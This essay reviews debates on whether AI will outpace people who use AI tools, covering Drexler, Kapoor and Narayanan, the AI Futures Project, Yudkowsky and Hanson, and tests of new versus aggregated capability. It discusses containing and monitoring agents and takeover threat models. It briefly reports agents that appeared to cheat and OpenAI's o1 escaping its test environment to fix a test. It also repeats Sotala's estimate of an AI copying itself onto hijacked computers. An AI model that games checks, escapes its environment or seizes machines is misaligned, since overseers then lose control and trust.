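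Recent mathematics fits this better than it fits Grace's original guess. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists results that AI systems helped to produce in ten days of November 2026, including a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. People still set the agenda, supply the first strategies and interpret the results, but AI systems do much of the work in between.

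The same shift is visible in software. In May 2026, Google announced that a few dozen AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92, with no human guidance in the final run. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, examined the announcement with three colleagues. The "single prompt" was many thousands of lines long, Google had not defined what counted as human intervention, and its team had rerun the task with new safeguards after the agents appeared to cheat. People had evidently done a good deal of work before the final run started. The reviewers still accept that agents can now work for very long periods on certain tasks with little or no help.

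If the remaining gap is small, other considerations can decide who gets the job, and Grace expects trust to be one of them. An employer who can't tell what an agent values, or how it will behave in a new situation, has a reason to prefer people with tools even when the agent does equally good work. This helps protect people's jobs where mistakes are serious, but less so as the agent's lead grows, because a large enough lead will tempt employers to accept the risk.

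### General capability without a general agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, takes the argument further in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He thinks an economy could have all the abilities that people expect from an AGI without anyone building a single agent that has them. He calls this Comprehensive AI Services.

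A service in Drexler's sense performs a bounded task, such as translating a document, and delivers the result. Developing a new service also consists of bounded tasks, which AI can take over one at a time. Suppose a hospital needs software to read a new type of scan. One service collects labelled scans, another proposes designs for a model, others train and test the candidates, and the hospital's staff choose among them. Together, the services are general because they can produce a new service whenever somebody wants one. Better development services can also help to build even better ones, without any system having to rewrite itself or pursue anything beyond its present task.

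Drexler does not rule out that someone will build an agent with broad, long-term goals. He argues that it would have to compete with services that were already superhuman in their own fields, and that people could use some of these services to monitor and contain it.

Developers have since taken a different route. They mostly train one general model and then apply it to translation, programming and other tasks, because general training turned out to work so well. Deployment looks more like Drexler's picture. Agents in specialised roles built Google's operating system, and one of them watched for cheating. General models help the moving baseline in one way, since a single product gives a buyer hundreds of tools. They also make tools and agents harder to tell apart, because the same model can answer one question and stop, or work by itself for days, depending on the software around it. People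 who planned to use tools against a misbehaving agent might find that the tools were the same model with the same faults.

*AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022), an essay by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, argues that greater intelligence should help least with long-range strategy, because the world is chaotic and extra calculation improves predictions less the further ahead one looks. It should help most with short-range work, such as writing a program or designing a molecule, which people can have done by AI systems that have no long-term goals. An AI that did have long-term goals would then face human strategists equipped with superhuman AI engineers, and its only advantage over them would be in long-range strategy.

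That is a better argument than a general appeal to human wisdom, because it gives a reason to expect people to keep up with AI in strategy but not in chess. But a small advantage can add up over many decisions. Suppose an AI strategist makes the right decision 55% of the time and a human strategist 50%. After 100 independent decisions of equal weight, there is about a 74% chance that the AI has made more right decisions than the human. After 1,000, the chance is about 99%. Real decisions are rarely independent or equal in weight, and one lucky choice can outweigh a hundred good ones, which is partly what Barak and Edelman mean by chaos. Their conclusion is more secure for a few momentous decisions than for a long series of small ones.

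The line between short and long tasks is also moving. Once agents can work on a project for a long time without getting stuck, leaders can hand over more of what used to be strategy. They could keep the last few decisions for themselves, though they would be choosing among options that machines prepared.

### Power instead of intelligence

Kapoor and Narayanan object to comparing intelligence at all. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet rather than as something like a separate species. They argue that power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, is what matters for AI's effects on the world. Human power has grown enormously because people have acquired better tools, while human biology has stayed much the same, and they see AI as another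 such tool. On this view, calling AI smarter than people who are using AI makes as little sense as calling a crane stronger than a building crew with a crane.

A September 2025 guide to *AI as Normal Technology* adds that advances in AI can improve both sides of a comparison between humans and AI, though its two writers expect machines to far outperform people in some fields. Slides Narayanan prepared for a World Bank conference distinguish three kinds of limits on human ability: computational limits, as in chess; intrinsic limits, as in writing; and limits of knowledge, as in medical research. More calculation helps a chess player much more than it helps a medical researcher who is waiting for trial results, and Narayanan concludes that most tasks aren't like chess. The original essay applied this reasoning to election forecasting and persuasion, and predicted that AI would not meaningfully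 outperform trained people at either.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which also produced the scenario *AI 2027*, mocks the objection to measuring intelligence. It says one could equally argue that no machine can be larger than a human, because size has several dimensions and a person standing on a train is in some sense larger than the train, yet a jumbo jet is still larger than a human. The AI Futures Project accepts that near the human level there will be many awkward questions about whether an AI or an AI–human combination is smarter, but expects them to fade once AI is far enough ahead.

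The same reply points out that people keep getting better at forecasting. A few gifted amateurs beat the professional pundits, and teams with software then beat the amateurs, so the current best is a poor estimate of what is possible. Kapoor and Narayanan were puzzled to see this used against them, since people improving with better tools is central to their own argument. Both sides are right that human performance has improved, but this history doesn't show whether it can improve as fast as AI does.

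The word "power" helps to explain why a brilliant AI without money, staff or permission might achieve little, but it is less helpful once people have given an AI all three. If a firm's managers approve whatever its AI proposes, the firm and the AI together are powerful by Kapoor and Narayanan's definition, but the definition doesn't show who decides how to use that power.

In 2026 the two writers stated their position more conditionally. The 2025 guide had presented the framework as true even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on AI's power, such as regulation, slow-moving institutions and experiments that take time, lie outside the system and would not be removed by a better design. Only a footnote conceded that the whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement came about. Narayanan (2026) made this exception part of the main claim in *What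 will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul. He called the framework correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave self-improvement as his example. He said that people should take the possibility seriously, but still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He ended with a vision of human–AI "co-superintelligence", in which people and machines together remain the thing to measure.

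### Whether the tools arrive in time

These arguments all hold only if the tools reach people before the AGI does. The faster AI progresses, the shorter the delay people can tolerate. If capability, on whatever measure, doubles every *D* months and the public gets each system *L* months late, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*). A three-month delay puts the leader about 19% ahead if capability doubles every year, but ahead by a factor of eight if it doubles every month. A delay that was harmless for years could therefore become decisive if progress sped up.

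In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that the AI available to the public is at most a few months behind the frontier. One reason is that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are close behind the best closed ones. They made the estimate to show how little time governments could gain by restricting access, but if AI keeps improving at its recent pace, it also supports the view that people's tools will improve as AI does.

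The view is harder to apply when laboratories hold stronger models than they release. Tomasik answered that even in a secret national project, the developers would have AI tools of almost human level to smooth the transition. This is a fair answer to the worry that a new system might escape its makers, since they would have the previous one to help them, but it doesn't address the position of everyone else. If one laboratory's staff use a model for six months before anyone outside can, "people with the best tools" means the staff of that laboratory, and everyone else has an older baseline and may not know it.

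The AI Futures Project expects most of the important developments to happen among the most aggressive adopters of AI. It argues that they set the pace of change, that cautious adopters hardly matter, and that the AI laboratories themselves are the most important adopters. The laboratories face little regulation, their staff are unusually skilled with AI, and little stops them from using a new model immediately. Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence that hospitals and courts adopt AI slowly is of little relevance to a company that uses AI to develop AI. Their better reply is that such a company still needs the outside world for chips, experiments and customers. This limits what the company can do with its lead, but it would still be ahead.

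People also don't always use the tools they have access to. Narayanan's slides cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. According to the 2025 guide in *AI as Normal Technology*, almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. Use then rose sharply when OpenAI made the software choose the model automatically. These figures date from 2024 and 2025 and are surely too low now, but they are still a reason not to assume that people use whatever tools are on the market. The rise in use of the thinking models also shows that a small design change can greatly increase how many people use a tool.

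Even the basic facts about use are in dispute. For example, estimates vary widely for how many doctors consult a machine about a patient, which was MYCIN's purpose fifty years ago. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. *AI as Normal Technology* cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The questions differ, and the first study may have counted much more casual use. A realistic baseline for medicine in those years could have been either a doctor with a chatbot or a doctor without one.

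Computer security is the best example of people adopting superhuman tools. Kapoor and Narayanan describe two kinds of program that have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Fuzzers feed software many odd inputs until it breaks, and symbolic execution engines work through the paths a program could take. Anyone could download these tools, including attackers, but defenders gained more overall because they had deeper access to their own systems and the security industry paid for much of the development. A language model that finds flaws looks like a revolution next to an unaided expert, but like a smaller, though real, improvement when the expert has these programs.

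The earlier transition was rough, though. For a time, teenagers could bring down the websites of major companies. Individuals can still adopt new tools much faster than institutions can. VentureBeat reports that a 16-year-old running her own AI pipeline on a laptop settled some of the mathematical conjectures resolved in November 2026. Attackers don't have to wait for an organisation to change its procedures either, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies do have to wait, and many are already poorly defended. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to fund AI-assisted security testing for them before they are attacked, but admit that the United States government has so far done little of the kind.

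## The view that a single AI can outrun people with tools

People would still have the same brains even if everyone received the best tools as soon as a laboratory finished them. Some writers think this alone would leave people far behind an AI that does all of its own thinking. Yudkowsky made an early version of the argument in November 2008, when he answered Hanson's question about why a small team of AIs should succeed where Engelbart's laboratory had failed.

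### Why Engelbart's tools gained him so little

At first Yudkowsky couldn't see how anyone might take over the world with a computer mouse. The plan made more sense to him after he read part of Engelbart's 1962 report and saw that Engelbart intended the tools to make their users more intelligent. Yudkowsky thinks Engelbart's mistake was to overlook how much of thinking people don't see.

His example is writing. A word processor lets people cut and paste, which is much better than retyping a page. But the hard part of writing is finding good sentences and good arguments, and the brain does that through processes that people can't observe in themselves, let alone adjust from a keyboard. If Engelbart overestimated by a factor of ten how much of a writer's effort goes into dealing with the typewriter, then a tool he expected to make writers 20% more productive would make them only 2% more productive.

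The same discount applies when people use tools to invent better tools, and it has a larger effect there. Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which depends on *k*, the average number of new fissions each fission causes. The reaction grows if *k* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. His example of a process that dies out immediately is an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. When it processes its own code it may become 50% faster, but it is no better at finding improvements, so a second pass gains nothing. He thinks Engelbart's tools were more like the compiler than like uranium. A 50% gain that leads to a further 10% and then a further 1% comes to about 67%, which is far too little to compete with an outside world that has a thousand times as many brains.

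Yudkowsky's other calculation is about where a company's progress comes from. Engelbart's laboratory bought its hardware and took most of its ideas from other people, as nearly every organisation does. If a company creates 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5%. Hardly anyone would notice, because companies and universities routinely put obstacles in front of their scientists that waste more than 10% of their potential. With both limits, Engelbart's 2% would apply to only 1% of the progress, for an overall gain of 0.02%.

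An AI could escape the first limit because the hidden part of its thinking is also software. If it finds a better way to come up with arguments, it can switch to that method and use it to look for the next improvement. It would escape the second limit gradually, as it took over work that a company has to buy from others. With the same 50% gain, an organisation that did 60% of the relevant work itself would progress 30% faster. Yudkowsky is cautious about how easily anyone could get that far. He points out that a self-copying machine could make 99% of its own parts and still depend on someone else for one last expensive chip.

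Hanson objected to the small numbers. He asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that an office worker with modern computers was only 10% more productive than one with 1950s tools, even at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that the size of a single gain matters less than whether it leads to more gains.

Hanson seems to be right about the size of the gain. Nobody could lay out a modern chip by hand, and Yudkowsky assumed his factor of ten rather than measuring it. Yudkowsky himself mentioned that engineers use theorem-proving software to design chips, and thought some uses of computers to improve computers came close to being repeatable. Yudkowsky's second calculation is more convincing. Office computers may have made everyone much more productive, but everyone could buy them, so no company got far ahead by owning them.

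Language models have since weakened the first calculation, because they draft the sentences and arguments themselves. They help people with the part of writing that Engelbart couldn't help with. This strengthens the case for people with tools, but because the model does that part of the work, it also raises the question of what the person contributes.

### Advantages of running on a computer

AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces ten advantages from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) discusses many of the same advantages and gives more numbers. ("Uploads" are hypothetical copies of human minds that run as software.) Both works compare a digital mind with a biological one. A person who owns the same hardware is harder to outperform, and can obtain some of the advantages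 but not others.

Speed is the most obvious advantage. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, or ten million times faster. Each thought would take many cycles, so a digital mind wouldn't think ten million times faster, but Sotala calculates that even a 10% advantage in speed would give it more than an extra month every year.

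People with the same processor as the AI can run any calculation they know how to specify, and they get the answer as soon as the AI would. But the processor doesn't speed up their own judgement of the answer, and hiring more people barely helps, as in Grace's example of the internet search. The AI may face a milder form of the same limit. Sotala notes that computing power has grown mostly through parallel processors, so new hardware might let a mind consider more at once without making it think faster.

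Considering more at once could be valuable in itself. People can hold only four or five items in working memory, and Bostrom expects a machine with a larger working memory to grasp immediately relationships that people have to work out laboriously. A person looking at a thousand items on a large screen still takes them in a few at a time.

People can share more easily in the benefits of copying. A human needs two or three decades before doing skilled work, and Sotala cites a cost of $216,000 to $252,000 for raising an American child to 18. Another copy of a digital mind costs only the hardware it runs on. Sotala also estimates how many copies of itself a digital mind could run on hijacked computers. He takes the largest hijacked network in the studies he cites, about 350,000 machines, and supposes that each is 100 times as powerful as a home computer of 2012. If a mind needs 10 trillion operations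 a second, the network could run 12,000 copies, each spread over about 29 machines. The 10 trillion figure is a guess, and home computers exchange data too slowly to share the work of a large model well, so the estimate is better as an illustration than as a forecast.

People can run thousands of copies of a program too, and they get the full benefit as long as the copies run without supervision. If each of 1,000 copies needs five minutes of supervision a day, that adds up to 83 hours, or about ten people's work. 100,000 copies would require about a thousand people. People then have to choose between hiring that many supervisors and checking less.

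Shared memory is harder for people to obtain. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program that synchronise their databases, so that every copy knows whatever any of them learned in the previous hour. Organisations have databases too, but people still have to read the records and practise the skills. MYCIN, for example, let any doctor consult specialists' knowledge, but consulting it did not make the doctor a specialist. Bostrom adds that direct transfer needs a standard format, so it would not work between all machine minds. Present language models have the advantage only in part, because what one copy learns during a task reaches the others only if someone saves it to a shared file or uses it in training.

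Bostrom and Sotala also expect a digital mind to benefit from being editable. It could try a change on thousands of copies of itself, test them at length and delete the ones that got worse. It could also design new mental modules, specialised parts that would do for programming or engineering what the visual system does for sight. Sotala describes Yudkowsky's proposal for a "codic cortex", which would recognise two differently written programs as the same procedure as easily as people recognise a blue object under yellow light.

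Sotala cites a standard production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining 43,000. The example supports his claim that software can improve enormously, but human researchers found those algorithms and human planners used them, so it also counts against the idea that only a digital mind can benefit. People can't edit their own brains, but, as Tomasik pointed out, they can edit AI systems, and they can run most of the same experiments on copies that an AI could. Sotala also assumed that developers could build an AGI to be easy to understand. Today's large models are instead produced by training, and neither their developers nor the models themselves can tell how they work just by inspecting them.

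The last advantage is a common purpose. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups of self-interested people struggle to achieve even goals they all share, because each member is tempted to let the others do the work. Bostrom's "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with one goal, would not have this problem, and Sotala adds that it would not need to spend resources on enforcing cooperation. Computers give people very little help here, because software can track who has done what but doesn't give a sales department and the engineers the same goals. Sotala considers the lack of a common purpose possibly the greatest weakness of organisations, which become less efficient as they grow and can lose sight of their original goals when small groups inside them take over.

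But identical programs don't automatically share a goal. If each copy's goal is to keep itself running, two copies on one computer are rivals. Sotala accepts that uploads might cooperate no better than people do now. The advantage depends on whether the copies are given a goal that refers to something outside themselves and whether they keep it as they learn different things.

Sotala also reports a contrary view from James Bach. In 2010 Bach, like Naam, counted organisations as intelligences, and he argued that AGI would make them stronger without changing what kind of thing they are. Sotala answers that organisations can't design new mental modules or obtain any of the cooperative advantages. His claim about mental modules is too strong if an organisation may include its software, but buying more computers won't give an organisation the cooperative advantages.

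### Why tools may turn into agents

People with tools might still keep up if nobody had much reason to build an independent agent. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that an AGI could work like Google Maps, which calculates the best route, displays it and leaves the driving to the user. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would be both more useful and more intelligent than such tools.

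The argument about usefulness is that people want results more than advice. For example, a driver wants to reach the destination more than to get excellent directions. Human approval also takes time. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, better software can at most double the system's speed. Gwern expects that law, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many agents failing together will slow the shift from tools to agents, but won't remove the pressure for it.

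Gwern's less familiar argument, about intelligence, is that learning goes faster when the learner chooses what to learn from. Suppose a program has to find the dose at which a drug becomes toxic to cells, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 units. If it gets results for randomly chosen doses, it needs about a thousand of them to locate the threshold to within a unit. If it picks each dose itself, it can test 500 units, then 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keep halving the range, so that ten tests are enough. Gwern cites a theoretical result of this form, in which the number of examples needed falls from roughly 1/*ε* to roughly log(1/*ε*), where *ε* is the acceptable error.

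Similar choices arise throughout an AI system. A neural network can choose which parts of an input to concentrate on and how long to work on a hard question. During training, a program can choose the next examples and the size of each adjustment, and another program can choose the network's design. A system can also experiment in the physical world. A robot that tries its best guess at gripping an object can learn from each failure, but a program couldn't learn gripping from a collection of random arm movements, because the collection would probably include no successful grip. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, learned to play like a professional by imitating human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself, where it met positions that had not come up in the human games.

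Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, and better wherever actions help. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, in which case it is a tool. He says the proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is worthwhile. A real agent with limited training might act when it shouldn't.

Two things limit what this proves about people with tools. First, many of the choices on Gwern's list happen inside programs that still wait for a user. Nearly all large language models use attention, the mechanism for concentrating on parts of an input, even when they answer a single question and stop. Second, the proof compares two machines, so it leaves open whether a person can supply the choices that the tool lacks. A chemist can choose those ten doses. Supplying the choices seems feasible when each is followed by a day in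 the laboratory, but hopeless when a program makes thousands a second.

Gwern admits that systems built this way are harder to make and need much more computing to train. But his forecast of demand has done well, since the leading developers now sell agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the same commercial explanation, that users want agents. It also makes the stronger claim that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven, whether or not their developers want this. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. This is good evidence that training can produce initiative nobody requested, but one example can't show how often it does.

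### Whether people are already near the limit

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at forecasting elections. They think trained people are already close to the best possible performance, because most of the remaining error comes from randomness in the world. If they are right, an AI's speed and the ability to make copies of it won't help much with some tasks.

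The AI Futures Project agrees that skills such as persuasion and forecasting have limits but sees no reason to think those limits lie at the human level. The most persuasive person in a village of 100 will usually lose to the most persuasive person in a city of a million, who will lose to the best in the world. The highest level humans have reached therefore depends partly on how many people there have been. Evolution also never selected people for accuracy in forecasting contests, so it would be a coincidence if human brains had reached the maximum.

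In a footnote, the project concedes that for forecasting, the limit could be exactly where people are now. A reader's comment below the reply raises the related objection that athletes keep breaking records, but by smaller and smaller amounts, as one would expect near a limit. Both points matter for the choice of baseline because the project's argument makes it likely that AI can beat the best human team, but doesn't establish by how much. The margin might be 2% or a factor of ten, and only the larger one would leave people with tools far behind.

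The two sides also disagree about how fast AI can learn from the real world. Kapoor and Narayanan contrast AlphaZero, which mastered board games in hours, with self-driving cars, which took over two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that some drive passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. It concludes that learning is slow because of the amount of data AI needs, which developers may be able to reduce, and not because of driving itself.

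The reader who raised the point about athletes has taught people to ride motorcycles, and doubts this comparison too. Learners turn the handlebars slightly left to go right, without being told to and without noticing. They seem to be using a sense of balance they already have, so the twenty-hour figure leaves out whatever evolution contributed. This is a good objection to the figure, but it does less damage to the project's conclusion, because an AI can also start from earlier training. Nobody knows in advance, though, how much of that training will carry over to a given task.

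The project's best argument holds even if no AI ever thinks better than the brightest humans. In that case, it writes, people would still face minds as capable as Einstein's that ran many times faster and that their makers could mass-produce. These AIs would differ from people only in speed and in how easily they could be copied, and neither advantage depends on where the limits of forecasting lie. Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction that AI will take a gradually larger role in its own development doesn't contradict this argument, because the project also expects gradual change, though of a kind that becomes very fast.

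Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, restated the project's position on November 10. They define the "Superhuman AI Researcher" milestone as roughly the point where a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than keep a team of the world's best human researchers with no AIs. They all think this will probably happen in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

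This is in effect a counterfactual baseline, because the human team has everything except AI. The test is demanding because the AI must compete with a whole team of the best people, but that team lacks the tool it would most want. An AI could pass the test even if a company with both people and AIs still did better than a company with AIs alone. Someone who prefers a moving baseline could therefore accept the whole 2027 forecast and still deny that people with tools will have fallen behind by then.

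The project's record on dates is mixed so far. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they raised the figure to about 75% in July. Most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. Others who follow the field closely expect a longer wait. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and the researcher Ege Erdil about whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50% and Erdil at about 20%. They thought the difference was not huge and that either figure warrants serious preparation. Their question compares AI with individual experts, so a yes would not show that AI had overtaken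 organisations.

### How the 2008 predictions turned out

Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about an event that has not happened yet, but they also made predictions about how AI would develop. About fifteen years later, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviewed the debate and scored those predictions.

| Question | Yudkowsky's view | Hanson's view | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a vast hand-built store of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
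| Will AI or emulations of human brains come first? | AI | Emulations, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
| Can AI systems easily exchange what they have learned? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Do improvements in one AI project help other projects? | Not much | Yes | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Does AI need the knowledge people have built up? | Not much, given the right design | Yes, a great deal | Unclear |
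| Will progress come from a few large insights? | Yes, perhaps ten | No, from a great many small ones | Probably Hanson |

Overall, the retrospective puts Hanson slightly ahead, though it allows that other weightings could give anything from a draw to a clear win for him. His worst miss was expecting serious AI projects to import knowledge from Cyc, which extends MYCIN's basic design to general knowledge and holds some 25 million hand-entered facts and rules. Language models learned from ordinary text instead and didn't need Cyc.

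The rows about exchange are the most relevant to people with tools. If improvements spread easily between projects, they also reach the products that everyone else buys. The retrospective scores both rows in Hanson's favor because most of the field now uses one kind of neural network, the transformer, so an improvement made for language can also help with speech and images. Engineers can also merge two versions of an image generator by averaging their internal numbers.

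Some of the comments below it dispute the first of these rows. One points out that two language models still have no good way to learn from each other except by training on each other's output. Another points out that developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch. Ideas seem to spread much more easily than learned skills. If so, rivals can catch up by building their own models from the same published methods, but Bostrom's hourly exchange of memories will work best among copies of a single system, which favours their owner.

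Yudkowsky's predictions were worst on computing power. He roughly estimated that a 2008 desktop computer, and perhaps even a 1996 one, could run a mind about as intelligent as a human's. AlexNet, the image-recognition program whose success in 2012 started the deep-learning boom, performed well largely because graphics chips made a much bigger network practical. From then until 2020, the computing used in leading training runs doubled about every six months. One commenter replies that developers have also matched the performance of older models with new ones a tenth of the size, which required better algorithms. That is true, but developers found those algorithms using far more computing power than any desktop offers.

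The evidence on whether an AI needs human knowledge is mixed. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, became superhuman in 2017 without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as support for his view. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can generate all the experience it needs. General-purpose models have had to start from an enormous amount of human writing, most of which their developers took from outside sources. Yudkowsky expected a 50% improvement to shrink to 0.5% for developers in that position.

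Another comment divides the credit differently, giving Yudkowsky a clear win for expecting AI to come soon and be very general, and Hanson a clear win for the importance of computing, huge investment and large projects that sell to the world. It leaves most other questions open until the events that the two men were really arguing about happen. Yudkowsky's mistake about computing power greatly weakens the case for a lone AI in somebody's basement, but does less damage to the case for a large company. He did consider what is now the most important case, an AI that a large agency runs on huge amounts of hardware from the beginning, and found it hard to analyse. A company that uses its own models to write its software and run its experiments probably creates much more than 1% of the progress it uses, though it still has to buy its chips.

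## How to tell a new capability from an aggregated one

Thousands of fast AI researchers in one company would produce many results that nobody had produced before. Such a result shows an aggregated capability if people with existing tools could have produced it with more time, money or staff, and a new capability if no feasible combination of people and tools could have produced it. The difference matters to competitors, because they can buy an aggregated capability if they have enough money.

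### The substitution test

A simple test is whether people could replace the AI, and at what cost. They may use anything except the AI being judged, as in a counterfactual baseline, and both sides must start from the same published work. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved a major problem in mathematics in 88 hours, but Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, points to the human research that came before. A fair test would compare those agents with a group of specialists who have access to the same papers.

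Suppose an AI reads the two million papers in a field of medicine in a week and lists every pair of papers that contradict each other. The test has four possible outcomes:

1. People have already done it. A research group published the same list last year.
2. People could do it, but it isn't worth the cost. At an hour per paper, the reading would keep 1,000 people busy for a year. If each costs $100,000, the list costs $100 million, and nobody has wanted it that much.
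3. People could do it, but only too late to matter. If doctors need the list within a month, to choose a treatment in an epidemic, the job takes 12,000 trained readers, and training them takes years.
4. People could not do it at all.

Strictly, only the last of these is a new capability. But in a war, an epidemic or a race between companies, a result can come too late to be useful, so an AI that is merely fast can have the same effect as one with a new ability.

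The outcome also depends on who the rival is. A government can spend $100 million on a reading list that a university couldn't afford. A large enough fall in price also changes what people do, even if it adds nothing to what they could do. Lance Fortnow, who studies how much computation different problems require, gives a small example in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). He noticed that he could use a new paper to answer a question he had wondered about in the 1990s. Working out the details and writing them up would have taken him a long time, so he had Anthropic's model Claude do it. Fortnow could have done the work himself, but he might never have got round to it.

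### Why more people may not be enough

The estimate of 1,000 readers for a year wrongly assumes that the reading can be split into independent parts. A reader can notice a contradiction directly only after reading both papers. If each person reads 2,000 of the two million papers, only about one pair in a thousand will be read by the same person. The readers have to compare notes to find the other contradictions.

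A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Ten people make 45 pairs, 100 make 4,950 and 1,000 make 499,500. Suppose everyone works a 40-hour week and each pair needs 15 minutes of conversation a week. In a team of ten, each person spends a little over two hours a week talking. In a team of 100, each spends almost 25 hours, which is more than half the week. Beyond about 80 people, each new member uses up more of the team's time than they add. At that size, the team does about as much work as 40 people who never have to talk.

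Real organisations avoid this by limiting who talks to whom. If the 100 people form ten teams of ten, and only the team leaders talk across teams, the number of pairs falls from 4,950 to 495. But leaders pass on what seems important to them, and may leave out the detail that would solve another team's problem. Software can help by comparing the claims from every paper, if readers enter them into a database in a standard form. However, somebody has to decide in advance what to record, and an unexpected connection may depend on something that nobody thought to include.

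Other work has to be done in order. Suppose a project would take one person 100 weeks. In the first ten weeks, each step depends on the one before it. The remaining 90 weeks of work can be divided among any number of people, but only after those steps are finished. Ten people would then need 19 weeks, and 90 people would need 11. Adding more people can't bring the total below ten weeks, but someone who works faster or finds a method with fewer steps could.

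Work is hardest to divide when every part depends on every other part. In a long proof, changing a definition on page 3 may break an argument on page 90, so someone has to understand how the two pages fit together. Mathematicians cope by proving intermediate results that others can use without rereading the details. This works well once somebody has found the right intermediate results, which is often the hard part.

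### The level-10 problem

In Grace's extreme example, a mathematics problem has difficulty 10, and hiring more people who can solve only 9s achieves nothing. This holds only if the level-9 solvers have no chance at all. If each instead had one chance in 100,000 of solving the problem in any given year, a group of 100,000 would have a 63% chance of solving it within the year. But a branch of mathematics may have only 50 people near the top, and they would take about 2,000 years on average. More people can in principle make up for less ability, but there are usually far too few people with even a small chance of success.

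A problem's level can also fall. Fortnow and one of his readers disagree about this in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), a post about P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Fortnow doesn't expect a proof in his lifetime, by human or machine. He compares using language models on the problem to getting a crowd of cavemen to work together on reaching the moon, because there is too much to do on the way.

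The reader, Patrick, replies that AI may soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of mathematical research in months or days, so being sure that AI will fail is like being sure that people would fail given hundreds of years. He gives the example of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres. A proof has to show that no possible arrangement is denser. That must once have looked hopeless, but mathematicians eventually did it with techniques that did not exist when Kepler made the conjecture.

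The cavemen's descendants did reach the moon with much the same brains. Each generation left the next better tools and ideas, until the trip had become a very long series of problems that people could solve. Many level-10 problems are probably similar, in that no number of people working today could solve them, but people of the same ability could a few centuries from now. An AI that did those centuries of work in a year would not need to be more brilliant than a good mathematician. Fortnow doubts that anyone, human or machine, yet knows which direction to pursue.

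### The factoring records

Factoring is the clearest real case for this test among the results of 2026. RSA encryption relies on two large prime numbers being easy to multiply but very hard to recover from their product. In 1991 the company RSA published a list of such products and offered cash prizes for factoring them. It closed the contest well over a decade ago. Peter Hall (2026), in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, reports that the previous record, a 250-digit number called RSA-250, took a team several months and thousands of computers in 2020.

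The record then stood until September 2026, when Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260. Early reports disagreed about whether AI played a part, but kjfriedo, in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, credits graphics processors (GPUs) and AI agents. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored a larger number with Claude and published the two primes in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on GPUs. The job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which implies roughly 1,100 GPUs running at once. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost a little over $500,000, although Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, notes that the GPUs were otherwise idle.

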